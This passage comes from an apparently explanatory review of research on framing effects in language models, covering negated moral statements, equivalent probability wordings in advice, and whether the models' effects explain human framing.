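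Elkins and Chun counted agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as support for the act.

| Models | Support when asked about "should" | Support when asked about "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 77% |
| Eight American commercial models | 25% | 34% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% |

Elkins and Chun point out that the two statements can't both be true but can both be false. Someone who thinks an act is allowed but not required can consistently reject both, and the scoring would count that as support for the act only when the statement says "should not". They doubt that this matters, because human coders found only one such opinion in 198 responses.

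The small models agreed with "should" statements 24% of the time and with "should not" statements 23% of the time. Elkins and Chun conclude that these models ignored the "not". A model that tends to disagree with any statement would produce the same figures.

The human coders also found that the simple scoring exaggerated support. Of 102 responses that it counted as support, 39 did not support the act, and 25 of those opposed it. The simple scoring showed support across the 16 models rising from about 28% for "should" to 42% for "should not". After adjusting the sample to represent all the responses, the coders found support in 34% of answers about "should" and 26% of answers about "should not". The coded sample is small, but it suggests that much of the apparent increase comes from forcing models to agree or disagree.

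The paper also reports 100% support among the small models for a sentence saying that the repairman should not save his daughter if it means robbing the store. That sentence negates the original but also adds a goal and a condition.

### Advice about a stated chance

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) has the best-matched pair of wordings. Models advised a user considering, for example, a medical treatment or an investment. The user mentioned either a 60% chance of a positive outcome or a 40% chance of no positive outcome, which are logically equivalent if the figures are exact. The study covered 240 situations, four levels of probability and seven models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.6.

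The models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of pairs, ranging from 22% for Qwen3-VL to 63% for GPT-4o-mini, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. In 92% of the changes, the negative wording made the advice less favourable by moving the answer from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no".

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether chance explained the changes. They gave three of the models more conversational versions of the questions, three times each. Answers to the same wording differed from each other 7% of the time, while answers to opposite wordings differed 34% of the time, so chance alone doesn't explain the changes.

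Stating both percentages reduced the changes to 6.7%, but this was almost guaranteed because the two versions became the same sentence. A more informative test left the user's sentence unchanged and told the models to work out both percentages, which reduced the changes from 34% to 23%.

The remaining effect may not be an error. A user who mentions the chance of failure may be reluctant to go ahead, and a human adviser might take that into account. Zhang and colleagues did not tell the models that the wording was random, so their results can't show whether the models were responding to a hint of reluctance.

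### What a match with people can show

Models seem less sensitive to wording when they write out their reasoning before answering. In the arithmetic problems, free-form reasoning brought most error rates below 30%. In Wang and Zhang's vote, the gap was 25 points for answers given with reasoning and 76 points for the rest, although the two sets may come from different models. Instructions to deliberate also reduce framing effects in people, but a model's written reasoning may not resemble human deliberation.

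Chandramouli and Gernand cite *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) as evidence that reasoning models are largely insensitive to framing. That study compared 20 models with 360 people, but its loss version replaced a chance of winning $100 with a chance of losing $100. Because this changed the outcomes, the study did not test description invariance. It found that none of the seven leading commercial models chose much like people; the highest correlation was 0.42.

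Even a close match between models and people would do little to explain why framing affects people. A model has no life or money at stake, so its framing effect shows that a system can produce the pattern without risking a loss. Fear of loss could still contribute to the effect in people. If fear led people to write in favor of gambling to avoid deaths that were otherwise certain, a model could learn that preference from their writing without having the fear.

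The same difficulty applies to information leakage. Human writing shows which words people choose in which circumstances, so a model could learn that people who mention the chance of failure tend to have doubts. But words for failure also appear near other unpleasant words, and a model that had learned only this association could give the same advice. Any cause of framing effects in people that also affects what they write could produce a similar pattern in a model.

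Models allow experiments that nobody could run on people. Researchers could train two copies of a model on texts that differ only in whether speakers' wording reflects the facts, and see whether both develop a framing effect. None of these studies did this. Ge and colleagues came closest by comparing open models with and without training in mathematical reasoning, but they did not use equivalent wordings. A clear result would identify something that can cause framing effects in a model, but researchers would still need to test whether it does so in people.
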